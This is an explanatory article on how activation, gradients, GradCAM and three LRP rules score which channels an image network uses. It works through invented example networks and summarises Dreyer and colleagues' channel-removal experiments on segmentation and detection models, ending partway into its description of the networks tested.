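# How LRP rule variants, GradCAM, gradients and raw activations compare as explanations of which features a network uses

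## What does it mean for a network to use a feature?

An image network is a program that turns the pixels of a picture into scores: one score for "ski resort", for example, or a score for "horse" at every pixel. To do this, it computes hundreds of intermediate quantities, which researchers call features. Many of these respond to something a person can recognise, such as fur, snow or a round button. Feature attribution tries to measure how much each feature contributed to a particular output, but different methods give different results. In the workshop paper *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) compared six methods: raw activation, the plain gradient, GradCAM, and three rules of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). An earlier version, released as a preprint in November 2022, did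 not include GradCAM. The main test in both versions was to switch features off and measure how far the output fell, which assumes some definition of what it means for a network to "use" a feature.

### Layers, channels and logits

A neural network consists of layers of simple computing elements called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by learned weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. In the notation of *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023), neuron *i* contributes *z*ᵢⱼ = *a*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ to neuron *j*, the contributions add up to *z*ⱼ, and neuron *j* outputs *a*ⱼ = σ(*z*ⱼ). This output is the neuron's activation for a given picture. The function σ is very often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive sums and replaces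 negative ones with zero.

Convolutional networks are the standard design for images in the studies compared here. In these networks, a small set of weights (a filter) slides across the picture and produces an activation at every position, forming a grid called a channel. Some authors call a channel a "unit", "filter" or "feature map". VGG-16, a much-studied network, has 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, and its last convolutional layer has 512 channels. Early layers tend to respond to simple patterns. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, found that most channels for whole objects appear only in the last convolutional layers.

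The final layer outputs logits, the raw scores before any conversion into probabilities. A classifier has one logit per class. A segmentation network, which outlines objects, has one per class at each pixel, and an object detector has a set for each box it predicts.

The gradient of a logit with respect to an activation is the rate at which the logit changes when that activation changes slightly and the other activations in its layer stay fixed. A gradient of 3 means that raising the activation by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.03. This rate is only certain to hold near the current image, because a larger change may switch a ReLU in a later layer on or off, which changes the gradient abruptly.

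### Present, sensitive, used

Suppose a logit is the weighted sum 3 × A + 0 × B + 5 × C, where A, B and C are three channels, each reduced to a single number. If A is 2, B is 4 and C is 0 for some image, the logit is 6.

| Channel | Activation | Gradient | Logit lost if the channel is set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 0 |

B has the highest activation, so the pattern it responds to is clearly in the picture. C has the highest gradient, so adding a trace of its pattern would change the score more than adding a trace of any other, but the picture contains none of it. The entire score comes from A, which ranks first in neither activation nor gradient. Whether a feature is present, whether the output is sensitive to it and whether the network used it to produce the output are separate questions, and a method that measures one can be a poor measure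 of another.

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) uses a car detector to distinguish sensitivity from use. The gradient shows what would make the picture more or less of a car, but not what makes it a car. The paper proposes that a feature is relevant if it is present and the model reacts to it, which suggests multiplying activation by gradient. In the table, that product equals the loss in the last column. In a real network, with many ReLUs between the channel and the logit, the two can differ.

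The difference between a feature being present and being used is easiest to see in a picture with several objects. One example in Dreyer and colleagues' paper shows a horse, its rider and a hurdle, and the output to explain is the outline of the horse. Dreyer and colleagues point out that the most strongly active channels may belong to the rider, or to no object class in the picture. This is because the network computes its activations before anyone picks an output to explain, so ranking channels by activation gives the same list for the horse as for the rider. A high rank is evidence that a pattern is in the image, but it gives no information about which outputs the pattern contributed to.

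The rider channels may well be relevant to the horse even though a rider is not part of a horse, because networks do use surroundings. In the same picture, LRP gives a channel for vertical bars, which responds to the hurdle, a share in the horse's outline. Dreyer and colleagues found frisbee detections that failed when they painted the dog out of the picture. When they left the pictures alone and set the dog channels to zero inside the network, the frisbee logit dropped by about 6% where a dog was present and did not change significantly where there was none. (As with channel C, removing what is already absent has no effect.) The same paper reports that removing "person" channels hurt surfboard detections more than removing "surfboard" channels hurt detections of people. In the training data, 97% of surfboards came with a person and only 5% of people with a surfboard. Neither a rider channel's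 activation nor the rider's position in the picture settles whether the channel counts towards the horse. The horse example compares activations with LRP relevance, so it illustrates the distinction without testing it. The dog channels are better evidence because Dreyer and colleagues intervened on them.

Researchers on language models encountered the same confusion. They often train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a property off a network's internal activations. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) summarises the objection Elazar and colleagues raised in 2021 that a successful probe shows the property can be extracted, but is no evidence for or against the network's using it. To test for use, they removed the property from the activations and measured the effect on the network's behaviour. *Representation in large language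 models* (2025) argues for a similar requirement on philosophical grounds. On that account, an internal state represents something only if it carries the information and the wider system exploits it, which one tests by altering the state and looking for a matching change in behaviour.

### Taking a feature away

If use means that part of the output depends on the feature, the natural test is to remove the feature and run the rest of the network again. Bau and colleagues ran the simplest version of this test on a VGG-16 network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They set the output of chosen channels to zero, without retraining, and measured, for example, how accurately the network could tell ski resorts from all other scenes, where guessing gives 50%. With all 512 channels of the last convolutional layer, accuracy was 81.4%. It fell to 64.0% without the four channels that mattered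 most for this class, which respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees, and to 53.5% without the top 20. When they kept only those 20 and removed the other 492, accuracy was still 77.7%.

Removing the same 20 channels only lowered the network's accuracy over all 365 classes from 53.3% to 52.6%. An earlier paper, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), had found the same pattern with single channels. Removing one has little effect on overall accuracy but substantially lowers accuracy on a few classes. Whether the network uses a channel therefore depends on which output is being considered, so a removal test has to measure a specific one.

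A network can also use a feature to a greater or lesser degree. Achtibat and colleagues examined a picture of a safe with a watermark across it. Some of the channels that supported the prediction "safe" respond to the white strokes of the lettering, and the researchers zeroed the 20 most relevant of these one after another. They found that the watermark helped the prediction but was not decisive, because the network had other grounds for recognising a safe.

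That last case points to the main difficulty with removal. What a channel's removal costs depends on which other channels are still there. Suppose a logit equals 1 − ReLU(1 − D − E), which is a way of building, out of a single ReLU, a score that rises with D and E and stops at 1. Let D and E both be 2. Setting D to zero changes nothing, because E alone is enough to hold the score at its ceiling, and the same goes for E. Setting both to zero takes the score from 1 to 0. An analyst who removes one channel at a time and puts it back will find that neither matters. One who removes D and then E, without restoring D, will find that the entire score hung on E. Had the order been reversed, D would have received all the credit. (The gradient does no better here. At the ceiling it is zero for both channels.)

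Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, connects this to an old puzzle about causation. Two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. If we test each rock only by asking whether the bottle would have survived without it, neither counts as a cause. In a variant, one rock arrives first, and the other would have shattered the bottle only if the first had missed. Mueller sees an analogue in language models, where researchers have found backup components that have an effect only after the component they stand in for is removed. Testing components one at a time is therefore bound to miss some of them, and Mueller thinks redundancy in trained networks is common enough for this to matter.

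It is less clear how much this matters in practice, as Mueller acknowledges. When several components push an output in the same direction, their effects often add up, as in the three-channel sum above, and removing any one of them alone measurably changes the output. Mueller also notes that nobody had yet demonstrated the pure two-rocks case in a large language model. The ski-resort figures don't settle the question for image networks either, because Bau and colleagues ranked channels by their individual effects before removing the top ones together, so a channel with a perfect stand-in would not have made the list.

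One principled answer is to average over all the possible situations. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, define a channel's contribution as the difference it makes when added to a subset of the other channels, averaged first over all subsets of a given size and then over the sizes. This is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of how to share the proceeds of a cooperative game. For D and E it gives one half each, which seems right. The price is that the number of subsets doubles with every channel, and the network they studied, Inception-v3, has 17,216 of them, so they had to estimate the averages from random orders of removal. The channels they found were important by any standard. Disabling the top 10 took the network's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and disabling the top 20 took it to 8%, while disabling 20 at random made no difference. (They fixed each channel at its average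 value rather than at zero.)

To compare the six scores with less computation, the experimenters rank the channels by each score and remove them cumulatively, starting from the top. Every channel after the first is therefore removed from a network that is already damaged, and the damage differs between methods.

### One channel, one concept

So far we have treated a channel as something to remove, but researchers go further and treat it as a concept, meaning a visual pattern that a person could name. Dreyer and colleagues do this because it gives the most fine-grained explanations, and add that their method would extend to combinations of channels. Achtibat and colleagues assume one concept per channel "for simplicity". There is some evidence for this view. When Bau and colleagues compared the channels of VGG-16's last convolutional layer with 1,825 labelled visual concepts, they found matches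 for 51 kinds of object, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. But the matches are loose. Their airplane channel separates airliners and warplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, but the region where it is most active and the region the airplanes occupy overlap in only 9% of their combined area.

The convention fails in two ways. First, a single channel may respond to several unrelated patterns. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) describe channel 1660 in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50, another standard image classifier, which responds strongly to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. To check for a hidden similarity between the two, they compared which channels of the preceding layer drove the response in each case. The two profiles were rather dissimilar, with a cosine similarity of 0.47, where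 1 would mean identical. The researchers could then split the channel into one for clocks and one for cauliflowers by sorting its incoming connections. According to *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023), Mu and Andreas had found that 31% of neurons respond to unrelated concepts at their strongest activations. Over a wider range of activations, the share was about 85%.

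The opposite failure occurs when the network spreads one pattern over several channels. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) gives this as one explanation for the mixed channels, and notes that researchers can often find a weighted combination of neurons that encodes a single feature when no neuron does so alone. Bau and colleagues' data show a milder form, with more than one channel matching "airplane" and more than one matching "head".

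A pattern spread over several channels is a more serious problem for a removal test than a channel that responds to several things. Channel 1660 responds to both clocks and cauliflower, but on a photograph of a clock, zeroing it removes only the response to the clock. The measured drop is therefore a fair measure of what the channel did for that picture, however the channel is labelled. When a pattern is spread over several channels, zeroing one removes only part of the pattern, and the rest may compensate, as E did for D. This may be why the detector stopped detecting the frisbee when the dog was painted out, while zeroing the dog channels lowered the logit by 6%, although the first result comes from a single picture and the second is an average.

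Merging channels that respond to similar inputs is not safe, because the network may use them differently. Achtibat and colleagues examined four channels of a VGG-16 network that all respond to buttons and keys, and that might look like duplicates to an analyst who relied on activations. All four were active on a picture of a remote control. According to LRP, the two channels for round buttons counted towards "remote control", the one for the layout of a computer keyboard counted against it, and the fourth contributed nothing.

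## How does each method score a feature?

All six methods work from the same few ingredients: how active the channel is, and how the layers above turn its activation into the output. A small invented network is enough to show how much the results can differ. It has five channels, A to E, each with a single position, and one output:

*y* = ReLU(2A + 6B − D) + ReLU(C) + 0 × E

Suppose that for some picture A is 3.5, B is 1, C is 5, D is 4 and E is 10. The first ReLU receives 7 + 6 − 4 = 9 and the second receives 5, and both pass these values on unchanged. E is the most active channel, but its weight is zero, so the output does not depend on it and *y* is 9 + 5 = 14. A, B and C raise the output, and D lowers it.

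### Activation

A channel in a real network has an activation at every position, so scoring the channel means pooling them into one number. In the 2022 preprint, Dreyer and colleagues tried both the maximum and the mean, which can rank channels differently. If one channel has an activation of 8 at one of 16 positions and zero elsewhere, and another has an activation of 1 everywhere, the first scores higher by the maximum (8 against 1) but lower by the mean (0.5 against 1). The 2023 paper reports only one activation score, and its results almost match the preprint's for the maximum.

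Dreyer and colleagues associate this score with NetDissect, a 2017 method that labels channels by comparing where they are active with regions people have outlined and named. In the invented network, activation ranks feature E first, even though the network doesn't use it.

### The plain gradient

The plain gradient brings in the layers above and leaves out the activation. Software computes it by backpropagation, which starts at the output and applies the chain rule one layer at a time. If neuron *i* feeds into neurons *j* in the next layer, then

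∂*y*/∂*a*ᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ · σ′(*z*ⱼ) · ∂*y*/∂*a*ⱼ

where σ′ is the slope of the activation function. For a ReLU, the slope is 1 if *z*ⱼ is positive and 0 if it is negative. A single backward pass yields the gradient for every channel in every layer.

The gradients for A to E are 2, 6, 1, −1 and 0, so E correctly gets zero. B ranks first, although its activation is the lowest of the five, because each unit of B adds 6 to the output.

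Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman had used gradients in this way to mark important pixels. For concepts inside the network, Dreyer and colleagues cite TCAV, a 2018 method by Kim and colleagues that measures how a class score changes when the network's activations shift slightly in the direction of a concept.

### GradCAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, set out to draw heatmaps that show which part of a picture supports a given class. The method has two steps. First, it averages the gradient of the class logit over all *N* positions of channel *k*, which gives the channel a weight:

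αₖ = (1/*N*) Σₚ ∂*y*/∂*a*ₖₚ

Here *a*ₖₚ is the activation of channel *k* at position *p*. Next, it multiplies each channel's activations by the channel's weight, adds the channels together and sets negative totals to zero:

heatmap at position *p* = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ*a*ₖₚ)

Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU to keep only the regions that raise the class score. Without it, the heatmaps sometimes also covered other objects.

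To score channels instead of regions, we can sum one channel's term, αₖ*a*ₖₚ, over positions. This gives *N* times the channel's average gradient times its average activation. This score leaves out the ReLU, which GradCAM applies only after adding the channels together, so a channel can have a negative score. With a single position, the score is gradient times activation, which gives 7, 6, 5, −4 and 0 for A to E. The plain gradient summed over positions is *N* times αₖ, so the GradCAM score is the plain gradient score multiplied by the channel's average activation.

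With more than one position, GradCAM and gradient times activation differ, because the average of a product is not the product of the averages. Write *g*ₚ for the gradient at position *p*, and drop the index *k*. Then

Σₚ *g*ₚ*a*ₚ = *N* · mean(*g*) · mean(*a*) + *N* · cov(*g*, *a*)

The left side is gradient times activation, computed at each position. The first term on the right is the GradCAM score. The covariance in the second term is positive if the channel tends to be active where the output is sensitive to it, and negative if it tends to be active elsewhere.

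For example, suppose a channel has two positions, with gradients of 4 and 0. If its activations are 3 and 0, gradient times activation gives 12. GradCAM multiplies the number of positions by the average gradient and the average activation, which gives 2 × 2 × 1.5 = 6. The covariance term accounts for the other 6. If we swap the activations to 0 and 3, the channel is active only where it doesn't affect the output, and gradient times activation falls to 0. GradCAM still gives 6 because neither average has changed.

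GradCAM originated in a setting where this cannot happen. Selvaraju and colleagues present it as a generalisation of Class Activation Mapping (CAM), a method for networks that average each channel of the last convolutional layer over the whole picture and compute the logits as weighted sums of those averages. In such a network, the gradient is the same at every position, so the covariance is zero and the GradCAM weight equals the channel's learned weight up to a constant factor. But a detector's score for one box, or a segmentation network's logits for one outline, depends much more on some positions than on others. The covariance can then be large, and GradCAM can credit a channel for activity unrelated to the object.

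Selvaraju and colleagues recommend applying GradCAM to the last convolutional layers, where they expect the best balance between meaning and spatial detail. In ResNets, they found that it distinguished classes much less well in shallower layers. Dreyer and colleagues applied it to roughly 20 layers throughout each of their networks.

### Dividing up the output

LRP starts from the output score and divides it among the neurons that produced it. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced it to find out how much each pixel contributes to a classification. The procedure first runs the network forward and stores all the activations. It then gives the output neuron a relevance equal to its logit and works backwards. At each step, it divides the relevance *R*ⱼ of neuron *j* among the neurons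 *i* that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions *z*ᵢⱼ = *a*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ:

*R*ᵢ←ⱼ = (*z*ᵢⱼ / *z*ⱼ) · *R*ⱼ

A neuron that feeds into several others receives a share of each one's relevance, and its own relevance is the sum of these shares, *R*ᵢ = Σⱼ *R*ᵢ←ⱼ.

If *z*ⱼ is just the sum of the contributions, the shares add up to exactly *R*ⱼ, so each layer's relevances add up to the logit. Bach and colleagues call this conservation. Most neurons also add a bias, a learned constant *b*ⱼ, to the sum, and the bias receives a share too. The inputs then receive a total of *R*ⱼ · (1 − *b*ⱼ/*z*ⱼ), which is more than *R*ⱼ if the bias and the sum have opposite signs. With a bias of −2, for instance, the first ReLU neuron in the invented network would output 7, but A, B and D would still receive 7, 6 and −4, a total of 9.

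Bach and colleagues define LRP by such constraints and leave the exact rule open. They also show that conservation alone does not guarantee a sensible explanation. For example, a rule could split a neuron's relevance in proportion to the size of each contribution, ignoring its sign. In the invented network, the first ReLU neuron has a relevance of 9 and receives 7, 6 and −4, so A, B and D would get about 3.7, 3.2 and 2.1. These add up to 9, as conservation requires, but D appears to support an output that it lowers. The basic rule above avoids this because a contribution that opposes the sum receives relevance of the opposite sign to the neuron's.

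LRP was invented to score pixels, but its backward pass also computes a relevance for every neuron. Achtibat and colleagues point out that a channel's relevance can therefore be read as a measure of how important its concept is. Dreyer and colleagues sum a channel's relevance over all positions. Summing suits LRP because relevance is conserved, so the total is the part of the output that LRP attributes to the channel, and the totals for all channels in a layer add up to the output. A channel that supports the output at one position and opposes it at another may have a total near zero.

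All of this takes one forward and one backward pass, whereas removing every channel in turn would take a separate forward pass for each. Dreyer and colleagues say LRP takes seconds per picture, while some methods that alter the input and rerun the network take minutes. *AttnLRP* (2024), which adapts LRP to the transformer networks behind language models, likewise describes methods that need many reruns as too computationally demanding for large networks.

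For a classifier or a detector, the relevance to divide is the logit of one class or one box. A segmentation network has a logit at every pixel. In both versions of Dreyer and colleagues' paper, relevance starts only at the pixels where the chosen class has the highest score. Each of these pixels starts with a relevance of 1 in the preprint and with its logit in the 2023 paper. A pixel that the network assigns to "horse" with a logit of 20 therefore has ten times the weight of one with a logit of 2 in the 2023 paper, but the same weight in the preprint.

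### LRP-epsilon

The basic rule has a weakness when a neuron's contributions nearly cancel. The denominator *z*ⱼ is then close to zero, and the shares can become arbitrarily large. Bach and colleagues therefore add a small constant ε to the denominator, with the same sign as *z*ⱼ:

*R*ᵢ←ⱼ = *z*ᵢⱼ / (*z*ⱼ + ε · sign(*z*ⱼ)) · *R*ⱼ

This rule is called LRP-epsilon. The constant ε keeps the shares finite but absorbs some of the relevance, or nearly all of it if ε is very large. With ε = 1 at both ReLU neurons of the invented network, the first passes on 8.1 of its 9 units of relevance and the second about 4.2 of its 5. The default in Zennit, the software that Dreyer and colleagues used, is one millionth, which usually makes the loss negligible. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of tissue images, instead sets ε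 to 1 in the classification layer.

With ε close to zero, the first ReLU neuron's relevance of 9 splits into 7 for A, 6 for B and −4 for D. C receives the 5 from the second ReLU, and E receives nothing. These scores equal gradient times activation. The same equality holds in any network built from weighted sums and ReLUs, and can be proved with the chain rule alone. In this example, each score also equals the drop in *y* when we set that channel alone to zero, because the first ReLU stays on in every case.

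Suppose that for every neuron *j* in some layer, the relevance equals activation times gradient: *R*ⱼ = *a*ⱼ · ∂*y*/∂*a*ⱼ. This is certainly true at the output, where the relevance is the logit and the gradient of the logit with respect to itself is 1. Now move down one layer with ε = 0. A ReLU neuron that is off has an activation of zero, so it has no relevance to divide. One that is on has *a*ⱼ = *z*ⱼ, so the *z*ⱼ in the denominator cancels the *a*ⱼ in *R*ⱼ, and neuron *i* receives

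*R*ᵢ←ⱼ = *a*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ · ∂*y*/∂*a*ⱼ

When we sum this over all the neurons *j* that are on, we can take *a*ᵢ outside the sum, which leaves Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ · ∂*y*/∂*a*ⱼ. By the chain rule, this is the gradient ∂*y*/∂*a*ᵢ. So *R*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ · ∂*y*/∂*a*ᵢ, and the same argument applies to the layer below. The result still holds with biases if *z*ⱼ in the denominator includes them, but the relevances no longer add up to the logit. It also holds with max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch, if all the relevance goes to that value.

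In a ReLU network, LRP-epsilon therefore computes gradient times activation, and its channel scores differ from GradCAM's only by the covariance term.

### Where the match with the gradient breaks

Some networks replace the ReLU with a smooth activation function. YOLOv5, one of the detectors that Dreyer and colleagues tested, uses the SiLU, which turns *z* into *z* / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) and dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. The proof above relied on *a*ⱼ = *z*ⱼ, which doesn't hold for the SiLU. When LRP passes relevance through a SiLU neuron, it uses the ratio *a*ⱼ/*z*ⱼ where the chain rule uses the slope σ′(*z*ⱼ). The ratio is the function's average slope between zero and *z*ⱼ, while σ′(*z*ⱼ) is its slope at *z*ⱼ. For a ReLU the two are equal. For a SiLU at *z* = 1, the ratio is 0.73 and the slope is 0.93. At *z* = −2, the ratio is 0.12 and the slope is −0.09, so LRP-epsilon and gradient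 times activation give opposite signs.

LRP ignores the slope of the activation function by design. Bach and colleagues note that once a neuron has its relevance, the way LRP divides it does not depend on the activation function, so the method also works for functions that have no gradient. However, ignoring the slope means that LRP-epsilon no longer gives a first-order estimate of what happens when we change a channel. It is hard to say in advance whether using or ignoring the slope is better, because the slope at the current value is accurate for a tiny change, but removing a channel is usually a large one.

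LRP's match with the gradient can also break where a network merges branches. ResNets and several detectors send a layer's output down parallel paths and add the results. This addition has no weights, so LRP needs a rule for it. Dreyer and colleagues insert a separate summing step and apply a Norm rule to it, which normalises the relevance. If two branches contribute 8 and 2 to a sum with a relevance of 10, a rule that divides relevance in proportion to the contributions gives them 8 and 2 and preserves the match. A rule that divided it equally would give them 5 each, and the match would fail in every layer below.

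Finally, the match between LRP-epsilon and gradient times activation depends on starting from the logit. With the preprint's starting relevance of 1 per pixel, each pixel's part of the score equals gradient times activation, divided by that pixel's logit. This gives less weight to the pixels the network was most confident about, so the two methods can rank a segmentation network's channels differently even if every unit is a ReLU.

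### LRP-gamma

Because LRP-epsilon matches the gradient, it also inherits the gradient's noise. *AttnLRP* describes gradient times activation as highly efficient but noisy and not very faithful to the model. Dreyer and colleagues attribute the noise in LRP-epsilon to neurons whose incoming contributions are much larger than their sum. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives 100 from one channel and −99.9 from another, and its output of 0.1 is also its relevance. LRP-epsilon gives the two channels relevances of 100 and −99.9. These add up to 0.1, as they should, but both channels look very important because of a neuron that hardly affected the network's output.

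LRP-gamma counts positive contributions more heavily than negative ones. Write *z*ᵢⱼ⁺ for a contribution if it is positive and zero otherwise. The rule is

*R*ᵢ←ⱼ = (*z*ᵢⱼ + γ*z*ᵢⱼ⁺) / (*z*ⱼ + γ Σᵢ *z*ᵢⱼ⁺) · *R*ⱼ

where γ is a positive number, 0.25 by default in Zennit. Positive contributions grow by a factor of 1 + γ, the denominator grows to match, and the shares still add up to *R*ⱼ. In the example, the numerators become 125 and −99.9 and the denominator 25.1, so the two channels receive about 0.50 and −0.40 instead of 100 and −99.9. The extra term in the denominator works like ε, except that it scales with the size of the contributions, and it absorbs no relevance because the numerators contain it too.

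For the first ReLU neuron in the invented network, γ = 1 doubles the contributions of A and B to 14 and 12 and leaves D at −4, so the denominator is 22. Of the neuron's relevance of 9, A receives 9 × 14/22 = 5.73, B receives 4.91 and D receives −1.64. C still has 5 because it is the only input to its neuron and receives all of that neuron's relevance under any of the rules. E still has 0.

The formula has a problem of its own when *z*ⱼ is negative, because the extra term in the denominator is always positive and may cancel it. With the default γ of 0.25 and contributions of 4 and −5, *z*ⱼ is −1, the extra term is +1, and the rule divides by zero. Dreyer and colleagues therefore use a generalised version from earlier work by Andéol and colleagues. If *z*ⱼ is positive, it is the rule above. Otherwise, it favours the negative contributions:

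*R*ᵢ←ⱼ = (*z*ᵢⱼ + γ*z*ᵢⱼ⁻) / (*z*ⱼ + γ Σᵢ *z*ᵢⱼ⁻) · *R*ⱼ

where *z*ᵢⱼ⁻ is the contribution if it is negative and zero otherwise. In the example, the numerators are now 4 and −6.25 and the denominator is −2.25. The second channel, which made the sum negative, receives 2.78 times *R*ⱼ, and the first receives −1.78 times *R*ⱼ. The principle is the same in both cases, since the rule favours whichever contributions determined the sign of the result.

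An ordinary ReLU neuron never needs the second formula, because it outputs zero when *z*ⱼ is negative and so has no relevance to divide. The formula matters when neurons pass on negative values, as they do with SiLUs and in ResNets, which add one branch's output to another's before applying the ReLU.

Even with γ, LRP relevance can be written as the activation times a modified gradient. Since *z*ᵢⱼ = *a*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ, and activations after a ReLU are never negative, we can take *a*ᵢ outside the formula and apply the factor of 1 + γ to the positive weights. The software computes the modified gradient with these adjusted weights and rescaled sums. For channel A with γ = 1, the modified gradient is 4 × 9/22 = 1.64 instead of 2, and the relevance is 3.5 × 1.64 = 5.73, as before. *How does the Input*Gradient Framework work?*, a page in the documentation for the LXT software package, explains that rewriting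 the LRP rules in this form reduces the number of operations, and credits the approach to a 2025 paper by Arras and colleagues.

### LRP-z+

The third rule ignores negative contributions altogether:

*R*ᵢ←ⱼ = *z*ᵢⱼ⁺ / (Σᵢ *z*ᵢⱼ⁺) · *R*ⱼ

It is what LRP-gamma becomes as γ grows without limit. If we divide the top and bottom of the gamma formula by γ, the terms *z*ᵢⱼ/γ and *z*ⱼ/γ shrink to nothing and only the positive parts remain. At the other extreme, γ = 0 gives the basic rule, which is LRP-epsilon with ε = 0. The three rules are therefore points on one scale, and γ sets how strongly LRP discounts the contributions that pull against a neuron. (Where *z*ⱼ is negative, the generalised version of LRP-gamma tends towards the opposite rule, which counts only negative contributions.)

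Under LRP-z+, A and B in the invented network divide the first neuron's 9 in the ratio 7 to 6, which gives them 4.85 and 4.15. D receives nothing, although the output would be 18 without it. If the starting relevance is positive, no channel can have a negative score under this rule. Dreyer and colleagues regard LRP-z+ as the most stable and least noisy of the three and use it for the heatmaps they show to people. Others object on theoretical grounds that the rule ignores negative contributions, which often affect a network's output.

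LRP-z+ appeared in the first LRP paper under another name. Bach and colleagues proposed a rule that divides relevance among positive and negative contributions separately and weights the two groups by α and β, which add up to 1. LRP-z+ is the case where α = 1 and β = 0. Another common choice is α = 2 and β = −1. In the invented network, this choice gives D a score of −9, more than twice what it subtracted from the output, and raises A and B to 9.69 and 8.31 so that the total stays at 9.

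### Why BatchNorm comes out first

Many convolutional networks follow each convolution with BatchNorm. After training, BatchNorm multiplies each channel by one fixed constant and adds another. If a channel has a learned weight *w* and bias *b*, and its mean and variance over the training pictures are μ and *v*, then the multiplier is *w*/√*v* and the added constant is *b* − *w*μ/√*v* (leaving out a tiny number that prevents division by zero). Pahde (2023) gives the formulas for merging these two constants into the weights and bias of a neighbouring layer. Dreyer and colleagues merge them into the layer before. The new network has one layer fewer and computes exactly the same outputs. Researchers call this kind of rewriting canonisation.

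Merging doesn't change a channel's gradient or GradCAM score, because a gradient depends only on the function that the layers above compute. The same is true of LRP-epsilon when ε is close to zero and the denominators include the biases. Merging matters a great deal for LRP-z+ and LRP-gamma, because they treat positive and negative contributions differently and BatchNorm can change a contribution's sign.

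Suppose a convolution receives 3 from channel F and −5 from channel G, a sum of −2, and BatchNorm multiplies it by −1. The result is 2, and G is the channel that made it positive. Merging the two steps doesn't change the function the network computes, but the contributions become −3 from F and 5 from G, so LRP-z+ correctly gives all the relevance to G. If we leave the steps separate, LRP-z+ passes all the relevance back through BatchNorm to the convolution, where only F's contribution is positive, so F gets all the relevance instead.

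A positive multiplier can cause trouble too. If BatchNorm adds 5 to the same −2 without rescaling it, the neuron is on with a value of 3, but the only contribution from below is negative, so LRP-z+ has nothing to pass relevance to. Dreyer and colleagues cite earlier work that found explanations improve significantly after merging. They could not merge some BatchNorm layers in YOLOv6 because those layers have no convolution next to them, so they used LRP-epsilon there, which avoids the problem.

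### Mixing the rules

Researchers often use different LRP rules in different layers of the same network, so the name LRP covers several recipes. In classifiers, they commonly use LRP-epsilon for the fully connected layers at the top and a more stable rule for the convolutional layers below. The study of tissue images uses Bach and colleagues' α and β rule for those lower layers. Pahde describes two recipes with LRP-epsilon on top, one using LRP-z+ below and the other using the doubled version.

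A channel's relevance depends only on the rules in the layers above it. In a classifier like VGG-16, only fully connected layers and pooling come after the last convolutional layer. Pahde's two recipes treat these layers alike, so they give the last convolutional layer's channels identical scores. With ReLUs and a small ε, these scores are gradient times activation. The recipes' scores begin to differ one convolution further down. Channel scores also do not depend on the rule at the first layer, where Dreyer and colleagues follow the common practice of dividing relevance equally among all inputs. That rule only smooths the final heatmap over the pixels.

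### Five channels, six scores

The table shows the results for the invented network, with LRP-gamma at both the default γ and γ = 1. The last column gives the order in which a removal test would remove channels. A channel with a score of zero comes before one with a negative score.

| Method | A | B | C | D | E | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 3.5 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 10 | E, C, D, A, B |
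| Plain gradient | 2 | 6 | 1 | −1 | 0 | B, A, C, E, D |
| GradCAM | 7 | 6 | 5 | −4 | 0 | A, B, C, E, D |
| LRP-epsilon (ε near 0) | 7 | 6 | 5 | −4 | 0 | A, B, C, E, D |
| LRP-gamma (γ = 0.25) | 6.43 | 5.51 | 5 | −2.94 | 0 | A, B, C, E, D |
| LRP-gamma (γ = 1) | 5.73 | 4.91 | 5 | −1.64 | 0 | A, C, B, E, D |
| LRP-z+ | 4.85 | 4.15 | 5 | 0 | 0 | C, A, B, then D and E tied |

C rises in the ranking through the LRP rows, although its score stays at 5. A and B share a neuron with D, whose contribution is negative. LRP-epsilon gives A, B and D their full contributions of 7, 6 and −4. As γ increases, D's score shrinks towards zero, and the scores of A and B fall because the three must still add up to 9. B falls below C when γ passes 0.82, and A does so when γ passes 9. C's score doesn't change because no negative contribution offsets it. Increasing γ therefore shrinks the negative scores and also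 changes the order of the positive ones, in favour of channels whose contributions are not offset by negative ones.

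## Which scores found the features that mattered in segmentation and detection networks?

A layer in a real network can have hundreds of channels, too many to check a ranking by hand. A practical test is to remove the channels in the order a method ranks them and measure how quickly the output falls. Dreyer and colleagues ran this test on four networks. In their 2023 results, LRP-epsilon came first most often and raw activation always came last. The order of the other methods depended heavily on the network. LRP-epsilon had also done much less well on one of the four networks in the 2022 preprint.

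### Four networks

Two of the networks outline objects and two draw boxes around them. One of the segmentation networks, a UNet, labels the pixels of street scenes from the CityScapes dataset. Dreyer and colleagues trained it themselves on pictures reduced to 256 by 512 pixels, starting from the weights of VGG-13, a smaller relative of VGG-16. It labels 74.7% of pixels correctly, but its mean intersection over union is only 35.1%. This measure divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions of a class by the area they cover together, then averages over classes. The gap suggests that the network does well on classes that fill much of the picture and badly on small or rare ones.

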